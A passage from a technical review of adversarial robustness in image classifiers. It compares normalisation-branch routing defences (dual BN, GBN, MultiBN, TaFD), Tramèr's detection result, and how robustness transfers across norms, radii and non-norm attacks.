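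Blending removes the need to identify attacked images, but the defender must still choose one value of w and accept the same trade-off for every image. The blend can also help with unusual images that nobody has attacked. Across eight variants of ImageNet, w = 0.9 gave the best average, 61.23%, though this is barely above the clean mode's 61.18%.

### Removing batch normalisation

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* avoids the choice of branch with a method called NoFrost ("normalizer-free robust training"). NoFrost uses a version of ResNet that rescales the weights of each layer instead of the values passing through it. The network therefore has no batch statistics that could mix clean and attacked images, and it trains with the ordinary mixed loss, which weights the two kinds of image equally.

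The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with attacks at 8/255. The last column uses a fast version of AutoAttack that runs only its two forms of PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Fast AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean images only | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Mixed, with batch normalisation | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| TRADES, with batch normalisation | 49.25% | 14.80% | 6.66% |
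| NoFrost | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

NoFrost loses only two points of clean accuracy and has the highest robust accuracy in every column. It also did better than dual BN in a direct comparison on the smaller ResNet-26, where the dual BN network took a weighted average of its two branches' raw class scores. With all the weight on the clean branch, dual BN scored 69.71% on clean images and 0% under one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD. With nine tenths of the weight on the robust branch, it scored 57.08% and 6.27%. NoFrost scored 70.13% and 6.34% with a single path.

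The improvement in clean accuracy may partly reflect a weak baseline. Mixed training with batch normalisation lowered clean accuracy by nearly 17 points here, but by less than one point in Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152, even though they trained with attacks twice as large. Their targeted attacks were easier to resist, which could account for some of the difference.

NoFrost is also less robust than its PGD results suggest, since its accuracy falls from 22.45% under PGD to 9.36% under the fast AutoAttack. Rebuffi and colleagues write that removing batch normalisation harms robustness against stronger attacks. Networks trained against smaller attacks usually keep more clean accuracy, but NoFrost scored 66.05% on clean images at 4/255 and 74.06% at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was much higher at 4/255, reaching 36.05% under 50-step PGD. At 8/255, the network may have partly stopped learning to resist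 attacks and learned to classify clean images instead. In that case, its high clean accuracy would come at the expense of robustness, as it does in dual BN's clean branch.

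## Can the system identify the attack type by itself?

A router chooses a branch for each image using only the image itself. The defender does not know whether or how the image was attacked, so this choice is a guess. The router is usually a small extra network trained on examples of each kind of image. Some routers only separate attacked images from clean ones. Others also predict the attack type, and the system has a separate branch for each type.

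### What a router's mistakes cost

A router for dual BN can make two kinds of mistake. It can send a clean image to the robust branch, which is a false alarm, or miss an attacked image and send it to the clean branch. Let d be the share of attacked images that it detects, and f the share of clean images that set off a false alarm. With the two branches of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the system's accuracies in per cent are

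clean accuracy: 94.91 × (1 − f) + 82.77 × f

robust accuracy: 46.19 × d + 0.10 × (1 − d)

If the router detects 90% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the system has a clean accuracy of 94.30% and a robust accuracy of 41.58%, close to what it would achieve if it always chose the right branch. A miss lowers accuracy almost four times as much as a false alarm, so the router should accept more false alarms to avoid misses. If it can estimate the probability that an image was attacked, it should use the robust branch whenever that probability is above the break-even point of 21%.

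When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. If ten images out of 10,000 are attacked, this router flags about 500 clean images and nine attacked ones. A system that refused to classify flagged images would reject all of those clean images to stop nine attacks. Dual BN classifies flagged images on the robust branch, so it loses only about 61 correct answers to false alarms, compared with about 1,200 if it ran every image on that branch.

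The formulas assume that the router's mistakes are unrelated to how hard an image is to classify. They also make the more serious assumption that the attacker ignores the router. An adaptive attacker can look for one change to the image that fools the clean branch and that the router classifies as clean. Almost any attack fools the clean branch, so the attacker can focus mostly on fooling the router. If this always worked, the system's robust accuracy would be 0.10%, however well the router detected ordinary attacks.

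### Do attack types leave different traces?

A router can identify the attack type only if the types look different from one another. *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) proves that they do for a linear classifier. The strongest ℓ1 attack changes a single value, while the strongest ℓ∞ attack changes all of them. At the same radius ε, the two attacks therefore move an image with n values to points that are ε√(n − 1) apart. *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats identifying the perturbation type as a separate problem and proves, for a toy task, that different types produce different distributions of images.

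The proof for the linear classifier assumes that every attacker makes the strongest change of its type, but an attacker who wants to hide the type can choose a different change. Perturbation sets also overlap. On CIFAR-10, shifting every value by 0.009 gives a change with ℓ2 norm 0.5 and ℓ∞ norm 0.009, within the usual limits for both. Such an image has no single correct type, although this does no harm if both branches resist it.

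### Gated Batch Normalization: one branch per norm

Liu and colleagues' Gated Batch Normalization (GBN) has four normalisation branches, one each for clean images, ℓ1 attacks, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks. Every normalised layer has its own gate, a small router that uses the layer's input to assign each branch a weight. The layer then outputs the weighted average of the four normalised results. If the branches produce 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the layer outputs 1.4.

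During training, PGD makes a separate batch of attacked images for each norm. Each batch goes through its own branch, and the gates learn from labels for each image's type. The defender no longer has to identify the attack at inference, but the developers still have to choose the three types beforehand.

Liu and colleagues tested GBN on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20, at radii of 12 (ℓ1), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 0.03 (ℓ∞). They also added two-way gates to dual BN, with all three attack types sharing the robust branch. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

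| Network | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set, trained on clean images and ℓ∞ attacks | 84.2% | 17.9% | 50.3% | 42.1% | 17.8% |
| One set, trained on clean images and all three types | 80.6% | 44.9% | 59.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| Dual BN with gates | 79.4% | 44.9% | 20.8% | 40.1% | 20.7% |
| GBN | 80.7% | 57.7% | 68.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

GBN was much less robust to a norm left out of training. Without ℓ2 attacks in training, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell from 69.5% to 41.8%. Without ℓ1 attacks, accuracy under ℓ1 PGD fell from 58.5% to 40.9%. An undefended network scored about 32% in both tests, so GBN gained nine or ten points against an unseen norm. Even that gain is uncertain. The undefended network scored 0.0% under stronger attacks at the same radii, so PGD was evidently too weak in these tests to measure robustness properly.

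There are also reasons to doubt the results on known attacks. GBN scored 56.0% under one-step FGSM, 58.1% under PGD with 1,000 steps, and 72.9% under an iterative version of FGSM. More steps should make an attack stronger, and when they don't, the gradients it follows are often unreliable. One of the figures for dual BN with gates is impossible. The paper reports 40.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 14.5% under Square Attack. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher.

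A later test supports these doubts. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) retrained GBN on a ResNet-34 and attacked it with 100 steps of AutoPGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, GBN's accuracy was 90.5% on clean images, 0.1% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 and 1.2% under an ℓ2 attack at 0.5.

This replication was not exact, since it used a different network and included five kinds of colour attack in training. The mix of training attacks can matter a great deal. MNG, another defence in the same comparison, scored 1.7% under the ℓ∞ attack with this mix and 39.9% with a different one. But GBN scored at most 1.8% under that attack across all 12 of the paper's combinations of dataset, network and training mix. GBN's original results should therefore not count as evidence that routing between normalisation branches works.

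The gates were only moderately accurate. In the original ResNet-20, the first gate correctly identified 80% to 89% of images of each kind and the last gate 63% to 69%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The network performed about the same whether it averaged the branches or used only the one with the highest weight.

### MultiBN: one branch per family of attacks

MultiBN is a similar defence for networks that recognise actions in videos. In *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, Lo and Patel (2020) gave it one branch for clean videos, one for changes limited by a norm, and one for changes that someone could make physically, such as putting a sticker on an object. Each of the last two branches is meant for a whole family of attacks, in the hope that it will also handle unfamiliar members. The second branch trains on ℓ∞ PGD at 4/255, and the third trains on an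 attack that covers a 30 × 30 rectangle of each 112 × 112 frame with an adversarial pattern.

A separate network estimates which of the three kinds a video is and sets the branch weights throughout the main network. Like GBN's gates, it learns from labels during training, but it makes one estimate per video instead of one per layer.

Lo and Patel left two attacks out of training. One alters a border ten pixels wide around each frame, and the other alters 100 scattered pixels per frame. The results below are for UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 videos of 101 actions.

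| Network | Clean | PGD | Rectangle | Border (left out) | Scattered pixels (left out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.0% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| One set, trained on clean videos and both attacks | 68.9% | 38.1% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 49.6% |
| MultiBN, branch chosen by hand | 83.7% | 46.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| MultiBN with its router | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% |

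MultiBN transfers well to the two unseen attacks, but each resembles an attack used in training. A network trained only on PGD scored 67.1% on scattered pixels and 0.6% on the border attack. One trained only on rectangles scored 54.0% on the border attack and 17.6% on scattered pixels. Developers using MultiBN may not need to predict the exact attack, but they do need to train on one from the same family. Lo and Patel did not test an attack outside both families. The transfer was much weaker on HMDB-51, a smaller video collection, where accuracy under the border attack was 7.8%. All these attacks used five steps, so the accuracies under attack are probably too high.

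The router lowers clean accuracy by 9.5 points compared with choosing the branch by hand. Choosing the wrong branch cannot explain the whole drop, because even the worst of the three branches scores 79.0% on clean videos. The rest may come from blending the branches instead of picking one, or from training the main network together with the router. The simple formula for two branches leaves out both effects.

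### TaFD: routing by frequency

TaFD, short for "threat-aware frequency decoupling", gives each group of attacks its own convolutional filters as well as separate routing. Xie, He and Fang argue that separate normalisation is not enough when very different attacks require conflicting changes to the shared filters. They trained TaFD on two AutoPGD attacks, one under an ℓ∞ limit and one under an ℓ2 limit, and on five attacks that shift the colours or lightness of the whole picture.

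These attacks differ in spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. Norm-limited attacks add mostly fine-grained noise, which has a high frequency. Colour attacks shift large areas together, so their frequency is low. TaFD uses this difference to group the attacks during training:

1. A Fourier transform splits each attacked image into frequencies, separately for brightness and for two colour channels.
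2. The program calculates how much of the energy is in the low, middle and high frequencies, the average hue in each band, and the balance between the two colour channels.
3. It keeps a running average of these numbers for each attack type.
4. Every 50 training steps, it sorts the averages into six groups by similarity. A matching algorithm keeps the numbering of the groups consistent from one sorting to the next.

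A small convolutional network, the router, then learns to predict the group directly from an image. With seven attacks in six groups, only one pair of attacks can share a group if no group is empty, so the grouping is similar to labelling each attack separately.

The router's prediction controls layers at the start of the network and of each later stage. Each of these layers uses smooth, learned masks to split its input into six overlapping frequency ranges. It sends the predicted group's range through that group's own convolution, called an expert, and adds the result to the output of an ordinary convolution used for all images.

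The router trains only on attacked images and has no group for clean ones, so it doesn't distinguish clean images from attacked ones. It sends every clean image to an expert trained on some attack. Accuracy on clean images is still high, at 93.7% on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34, TaFD had the highest average robust accuracy in the comparison. The table includes two versions of TaFD with parts removed. ACE is one of the colour attacks.

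| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ACE | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on all seven attacks | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| GBN | 65.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 15.7% | 9.7% |
| TaFD without diagnosis (no groups or router) | 73.0% | 10.0% | 25.8% | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| TaFD without consistent group numbers | 68.7% | 11.1% | 27.3% | 16.0% | 18.1% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

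The average makes TaFD look safer than it is, because an attacker can choose the type of attack. Here the ℓ∞ attack would reduce accuracy to only 13.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same architecture averaged 12.2%, below MNG's 14.1%.

A second experiment replaced the colour attacks other than ACE with two new kinds, one that bends the image and one that moves it along a learned model of natural images. The new attacks appear to have been part of training too, although Xie, He and Fang describe the experiment as a test of generalisation to broader threats. The method generates training examples for every attack type in the set. TaFD's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also changes from 93.7% to 93.5% between the two experiments, which indicates that the network was retrained. The two defences that kept their own training procedures each have the same clean accuracy in both experiments. As far as the paper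 shows, TaFD was trained on every attack type in the tests, so we can't tell from the results how its router would handle an unfamiliar one.

### When the attacker also targets the router

Xie, He and Fang tested TaFD against attackers who know about the router. These attackers try to make both the network misclassify the image and the router choose the wrong group. A weight λ sets the importance of the second goal, from 0 (the ordinary attack) to 10.

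As λ rose, the attack on the router reduced the router's accuracy to nearly zero for the ℓ∞ attack and for ReColorAdv, one of the colour attacks. The network's robust accuracy still did not fall for any of the seven attacks.

The paper offers two explanations. First, a change can fool the router only by resembling another type of attack, and the expert that receives it has learned to resist that type. Second, the goals of fooling the router and causing a misclassification conflict, so optimising a change for the first makes it less effective at the second.

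If the second explanation is right, the combined attack is weaker than the ordinary one, so the test provides less evidence of TaFD's strength. There is evidence that this happened with ALA, an attack on lightness. The router stayed accurate even at λ = 10, but robust accuracy still rose. The first explanation cannot account for that rise, because the router was still sending these images to the right expert.

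MultiBN and GBN show a similar pattern. Lo and Patel used the same kind of combined attack on MultiBN, and its accuracy rose as they put more weight on fooling the router. Liu and colleagues further altered attacked images to fool GBN's gates. The first gate's accuracy on ℓ1 attacks fell from 85.2% to 48.2%, but the network classified 71% to 73% of the images correctly, more than under ordinary PGD.

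Fooling the router helps an attacker only if the chosen branch then misclassifies the image. A stronger test would pick a wrong branch and build an attack that both fools that branch and makes the router choose it. The attacker could try this for every branch and keep the most effective attack. The tests of TaFD and MultiBN did not do this.

Lo and Patel built attacks against one branch and ran them through another, a case that studies of dual BN do not address. Their measurements on individual branches show how much the attacker might gain.

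| Attack and the branch it was built against | Clean branch | Norm branch | Physical branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, built against the clean branch | 21.3% | 72.6% | 46.4% |
| PGD, built against the norm branch | 50.9% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| Rectangle, built against the norm branch | 17.9% | 7.7% | 76.4% |
| Rectangle, built against the physical branch | 56.6% | 48.2% | 65.6% |

Sending an attack to the wrong branch can help the defender. PGD built against the norm branch does slightly less damage on the clean branch, so attacks on a robust branch do not always transfer as well as experiments on separate networks suggested. But choosing the right branch clearly matters in MultiBN, because accuracy would fall from 65.6% to 7.7% if an attacker could build rectangle attacks for the norm branch and force them into it. The attacker would also have to fool the router within the same perturbation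 budget, so the true accuracy could be higher.

It is less clear how much TaFD benefits from identifying the attack correctly. Its robust accuracy holds up when the router is almost always wrong, yet removing diagnosis lowers the average from 31.9% to 26.0%. These results are compatible because the second comparison removes the separate experts as well as the router. The 5.9-point drop therefore includes the loss of any benefit from training different filters on different attacks, and correct routing at inference might account for only a small part of it.

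The version without consistent group numbers supports this reading. It has experts and a router, but the attacks assigned to each expert keep changing during training, and it does worse than using no groups. Consistent assignment during training is therefore essential. Xie, He and Fang do not report a direct test of the router's value, which would keep the trained network fixed and send ordinary attacked images to randomly chosen experts. If accuracy barely changed, TaFD's robustness would come from specialised training, and identifying the attack would matter little.

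### Why reliable detection is so hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that recognising an altered image and classifying it correctly despite the alteration are closely equivalent problems, although the first sounds easier.

The proof concerns a detector that either classifies an image or rejects it. The detector is robust on a clean image at radius ε if it classifies that image correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at half the radius. To classify an image x̂, it works as follows:

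1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the class it gives that image.

Suppose x̂ is an altered version of a clean image x, within ε/2 of it. The search must find an accepted image, because x itself is in range. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. The detector is robust there, so the class it gives must be correct.

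A detector that is robust on 90% of images at ε = 8/255 would therefore imply a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy at that radius.

The result holds for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector. But the proof does not give a practical classifier, because searching every nearby image is not feasible for a neural network. It also leaves open whether fast detection could be possible where fast classification is not. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation of this kind to gain robustness, which seemed to be limited by a lack of data. A claim of very strong detection should therefore be as surprising as the equivalent claim about classification.

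Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier labels any other image within ε/2 of it differently. Its guaranteed accuracy on clean images is only the original classifier's robust accuracy.

Tramèr applied the first result to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied the existence of classifiers far more robust than any then known. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

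The same check works for a dual BN router. Its clean branch becomes a detector if the system rejects every image that the router flags. A router that caught every harmful change at 8/255 without false alarms would imply a classifier with 94.91% robust accuracy at 4/255. The imperfect router in the worked example implies about 81%, if its 90% detection rate holds against adaptive attacks and its mistakes are independent of the clean branch's. That is slightly more than the best result in 2021, and it would come from a small ResNet-18. This gives good reason to doubt that such detection rates would hold against an attacker who knows about the router, though a router may well reach them on ordinary PGD images.

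Tramèr's theorem implies that detection is not an easy way around the difficulty of robust classification. The theorem still leaves room for routing, because a router that misses some attacks can improve on a fixed branch, and a system such as TaFD may not need its router to be right very often.

### Measuring the statistics again at inference

Instead of guessing which stored statistics to use, a network can measure new ones from the images it receives. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*, did this with adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. For each channel, they combined the mean of the incoming batch with the stored mean:

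new mean = ρ · batch mean + (1 − ρ) · stored mean

The method updates the standard deviation in the same way. With ρ = 0 the network behaves as usual, and with ρ = 1 it normalises using statistics from the incoming images only. The method needs no router or attack-type labels.

New batch normalisation statistics improved accuracy on random noise. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 scored 0.4% on images with strong Gaussian noise, and 44.9% with the new statistics. Its accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 62.8% to 60.8%. On the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, average accuracy rose from 32.2% to 51.7%.

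The gain against attacks was smaller. Accuracy under a 100-step ℓ∞ PGD attack rose from 34.2% to 41.1%. For a second network, trained and tested on ℓ2 attacks at radius 3, it rose from 35.4% to 37.0%. Part of the gain may come from a weaker attack. Because the statistics now depend on the whole batch, Nandy and colleagues built the attacks against ten stand-in networks, whose statistics came from images with random changes. An attacker who could account for the actual batch might lower accuracy further.

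The method also needs many images of the same kind. On the strong noise, accuracy was 11.5% with batches of eight, 41.4% with batches of 64 and 44.8% with batches of 512. The method therefore suits a camera in fog, where every picture has the same problem, but not a single attacked image in a batch with 511 clean ones. That image contributes only about 0.2% of the batch mean, so the network would normalise it with almost clean statistics. To form a batch of attacked images, the defender would first have to identify them.

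Recomputing μ and σ cannot replace the choice of branch in dual BN either, because it leaves γ and β unchanged and so cannot make the clean branch robust.

It also makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, a dependence that stored statistics are meant to prevent. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) shows that someone who controls part of a shared batch can manipulate the network's predictions for other people's images.

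## Why does resistance to one attack type often fail against another?

A network with plain adversarial training needs no router, but its training covers only one perturbation set. Its resistance to other attacks depends partly on how much their perturbation sets overlap with that one. The overlap can be surprisingly slight even when all the sets look "small".

### How the norm balls overlap

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 overlap, but neither contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ ball, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 and so falls outside the ℓ2 ball. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 stays within the ℓ2 ball but far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

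Complete resistance to changes under one norm would guarantee some resistance under the other. If no ℓ2 change up to length 1 could fool a network on images with 3072 values, no ℓ∞ change below 1/√3072 could fool it. That is about 4.6/255, more than half the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Complete resistance to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 would guarantee resistance to ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 0.031, because a longer change could fall entirely on one value and exceed the ℓ∞ limit.

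To show what this means for training, the table applies the earlier formulas for a linear unit, ε‖w‖₁ for an ℓ∞ attack and ε‖w‖₂ for an ℓ2 attack, to two units that read all 3,072 values.

| Weights | Drop under ℓ∞, 8/255 | Drop under ℓ2, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on one value, 0 on the rest | 0.031 | 1 |
| 1/3,072 on every value | 0.031 | 0.018 |

ℓ∞ training penalises both units equally, so it gives the network no reason to avoid the first one, which loses 32 times as much to the ℓ2 attacker as to the ℓ∞ attacker. The opposite mismatch is much milder. Whatever the weights, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 lowers the score by at most 1.74 times as much as an ℓ2 attack of radius 1. At these radii, ℓ2 training should therefore transfer to ℓ∞ attacks better than ℓ∞ training transfers to ℓ2 attacks.

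The comparison depends on the size of the image. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is an ℓ2 distance of 12.2 from the image. An ℓ2 attack of radius 1 is much weaker on an image of this size than on a CIFAR-10 image.

### Recolouring, bending and blurring

Some changes that people barely notice are large in every norm. Take a 32 × 32 picture whose left half is black and right half is white.

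| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the edge one pixel to the left | 1 | 9.8 |
| Blur the edge by averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours | 0.33 | 4.6 |
| Tint the white half by lowering its red values by 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.13 |
| Usual limits | 0.031 | 0.5 or 1 |

Moving the edge changes only one column, but all 96 values in it change from 0 to 1. Bending a picture does this to many edges at once. The tint exceeds the usual limits only slightly, while the other two changes far exceed them.

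Developers can't solve this by training with a much larger ball. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then tell the pictures apart.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed people an original photograph and an altered one for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. Attacks that people noticed about equally often differed widely in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size. To cover all of them, norm-based training would need a radius so large that the network would perform poorly.

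An attacker can depart from the training attack by using another algorithm on the same perturbation set, a larger radius, another norm, or a kind of change that no norm describes well. Resistance carries over much better in some of these cases than in others.

### Another algorithm on the same perturbation set

In the revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues attacked two ImageNet classifiers at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. One was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 8/255. The other used DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on a huge collection of images, without adversarial training.

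| Attack at 4/255 | ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50-step PGD | 38.9% | 15.3% |
| AutoAttack's first version of PGD | 37.9% | 0.8% |
| Both of AutoAttack's versions of PGD | 33.8% | 0.0% |

When the attack algorithm changed, the adversarially trained network lost five points of accuracy and DINOv2 lost all of its. DINOv2 therefore had no real robustness at this radius, and ordinary PGD had failed to find its errors.

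Training on a weak attack can produce the same illusion. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) put a "purifier", a generative network that repaints each image, in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier and fine-tuned the purifier on FGSM examples. In one version, which blanks out random patches for the purifier to fill in, accuracy was 91.99% under FGSM but 36.72% under 20-step PGD at the same radius. When the system also added random noise before blanking the patches, the figures were 89.84% and 84.57%. The attacks only approximated the purifier's gradients, so the true robustness is probably lower, but the contrast between the two versions is still large.

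The first version resembles the FGSM-trained classifiers that scored 0.00% under AutoAttack. In both cases the developers chose the right norm and radius, but the training attack searched the set of allowed perturbations too narrowly. Developers can address this by using a stronger training attack, without knowing which algorithm an attacker will choose.

### A larger radius

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a separate ResNet-18 at each of several ℓ∞ radii and tested each model at every radius. The CIFAR-10 results below are accuracies under 20-step PGD.

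| Training radius | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Hou and Liu's conclusion that robustness learned at one radius generalises poorly to others seems too pessimistic for neighbouring radii. The network trained at 4/255 falls from 65.51% to 36.57% when the attack's radius doubles, but most of that drop comes from the stronger attack, since a network trained at 8/255 would score only 6.5 points more. The disadvantage is greater when the training and attack radii are further apart. On Tiny-ImageNet, a wider network trained at 1/255 scored 3.47% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for one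 trained at 8/255.

Accuracy under AutoAttack shows a similar decline. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), a CIFAR-10 network trained at a radius of 8/255 scored 47.47% at that radius and 28.09% at 12/255. Another network, trained at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, fell from 66.65% to 34.72% when the attack radius doubled.

*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) gives a reason to expect resistance to decline gradually. Let L(ε) be the highest loss that an ℓ2 attack of radius ε can cause on an image. If L has slope λ at the training radius, increasing the radius by a small amount Δ raises L by about λΔ. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the radius increases by 0.2, L rises by about 0.1.

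The argument also applies to perturbation sets of other shapes. If the worst change in such a set has an ℓ2 length of ε + Δ, it lies in the ℓ2 ball of that radius, so it cannot raise the loss above L(ε + Δ). However, the approximation holds only for small Δ, so it is not useful for the moved edge, whose ℓ2 length is nearly ten times a training radius of 1.

Training at too large a radius is safer than training at too small a radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. A defender who is unsure of the radius can therefore err on the high side, but this lowers accuracy on clean images, as the first column of the table shows.

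### Another norm

*RobustBench* (2020) lists results separately for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions such as blur, so public rankings like this show little about whether resistance to attacks in one norm carries over to another. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 against each type of attack, then tested it against that type and the others. The table shows each network's accuracy. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 columns come from AutoAttack, at radii of 8/255 and 1 respectively. StAdv is a spatial attack that distorts the image, and ReColorAdv changes the image's colours.

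| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. An attacker who can choose among the four types fools every network in the table almost every time.

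The results for the two norms fit the geometry. The ℓ2-trained network came within ten points of the ℓ∞-trained one under ℓ∞ attacks, while the ℓ∞-trained network was almost 29 points behind under ℓ2 attacks. The asymmetry was stronger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where Laidlaw and colleagues used their human study to choose attacks of similar visibility. There, the ℓ2-trained network scored 46.1% under ℓ∞ attacks, while the ℓ∞-trained network scored 3.7% under ℓ2 attacks.

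But ℓ2 training is not better at every radius. Dai and colleagues also trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ℓ2 radius of only 0.5. That network scored 84.99% under the attack it had trained on and 0.00% once the attacker could also use ℓ∞ changes of 12/255, which can have an ℓ2 length of 18 on a 224 × 224 image. Good transfer to another norm may mean only that the second attack was weak. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 49.63% whether or not the attacker could also use ℓ2 changes up to a length of 1, because such changes are so weak on images this large.

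*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) extends such tests to six datasets, with networks trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. It runs four algorithms under each of three norms and counts the combinations as 12 types of attack. Changing the norm changes the perturbation set, but changing the algorithm does not. The 12 tests therefore mix resistance to different algorithms with resistance to different norms, and the results for the two are very different. A network could do well on the four ℓ∞ tests and still have little resistance to attacks under the other two norms.

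### Changes that no norm describes well

In the CIFAR-10 table, both networks trained on norm attacks do badly against bending, and the network trained on bending has practically no resistance to attacks in either norm. A bent picture takes each of its values from nearby points in the original, so bending changes nothing in a region of uniform colour. Training on bent pictures therefore does not teach the network to resist changes there. An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attack can alter such regions freely, but an ℓ∞ attack cannot move an edge, as bending can.

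Recolouring is an exception, as the ℓ∞-trained network scores 54.5% against it, compared with 49.0% against the attack used in training. A recolouring attack can exceed the ℓ∞ limit, but it has much less freedom because it shifts large areas in the same direction. For a linear unit with weights (2, −2, 2, −2), an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can change each value in a different direction and lower the score by 0.25. Raising all four values by 0.05 leaves the score unchanged because the effects cancel. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Dai and colleagues, recolouring did not fool the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on any image that it had classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. However, a network trained on recolouring scored only 8.5% under ℓ∞ attacks, which can push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions.

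To measure this kind of transfer more broadly, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark in an earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. It used six attacks. One was an ℓ1 attack, and the other five worked as follows:

- Elastic bends the picture.
- JPEG alters the picture's compressed code, then converts it back to pixels.
- Fog adds a fog-like haze and adjusts its pattern.
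- Snow adds snowflakes and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor covers the picture with striped noise.

All five attacks search with gradients, much as PGD does, but differ from it mainly in what they adjust. A PGD attack on pixels limits the change to each pixel value, whereas Snow, for instance, limits the settings that control the snowflakes. The attacker therefore searches a different set of perturbations, which may include very large pixel changes.

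Accuracies under mild and heavy fog aren't comparable, so the benchmark compares each network with networks trained against the attack being tested. The score, which OpenAI (2019) announced under the same title, starts with the sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes. This is divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieved at those sizes, then multiplied by 100. If the network's accuracies add up to 200 and the best ones to 400, the score is 50. The table shows scores on ImageNet-100 for ResNet-50s with different ℓ∞ training. The last column averages the scores for the six benchmark attacks.

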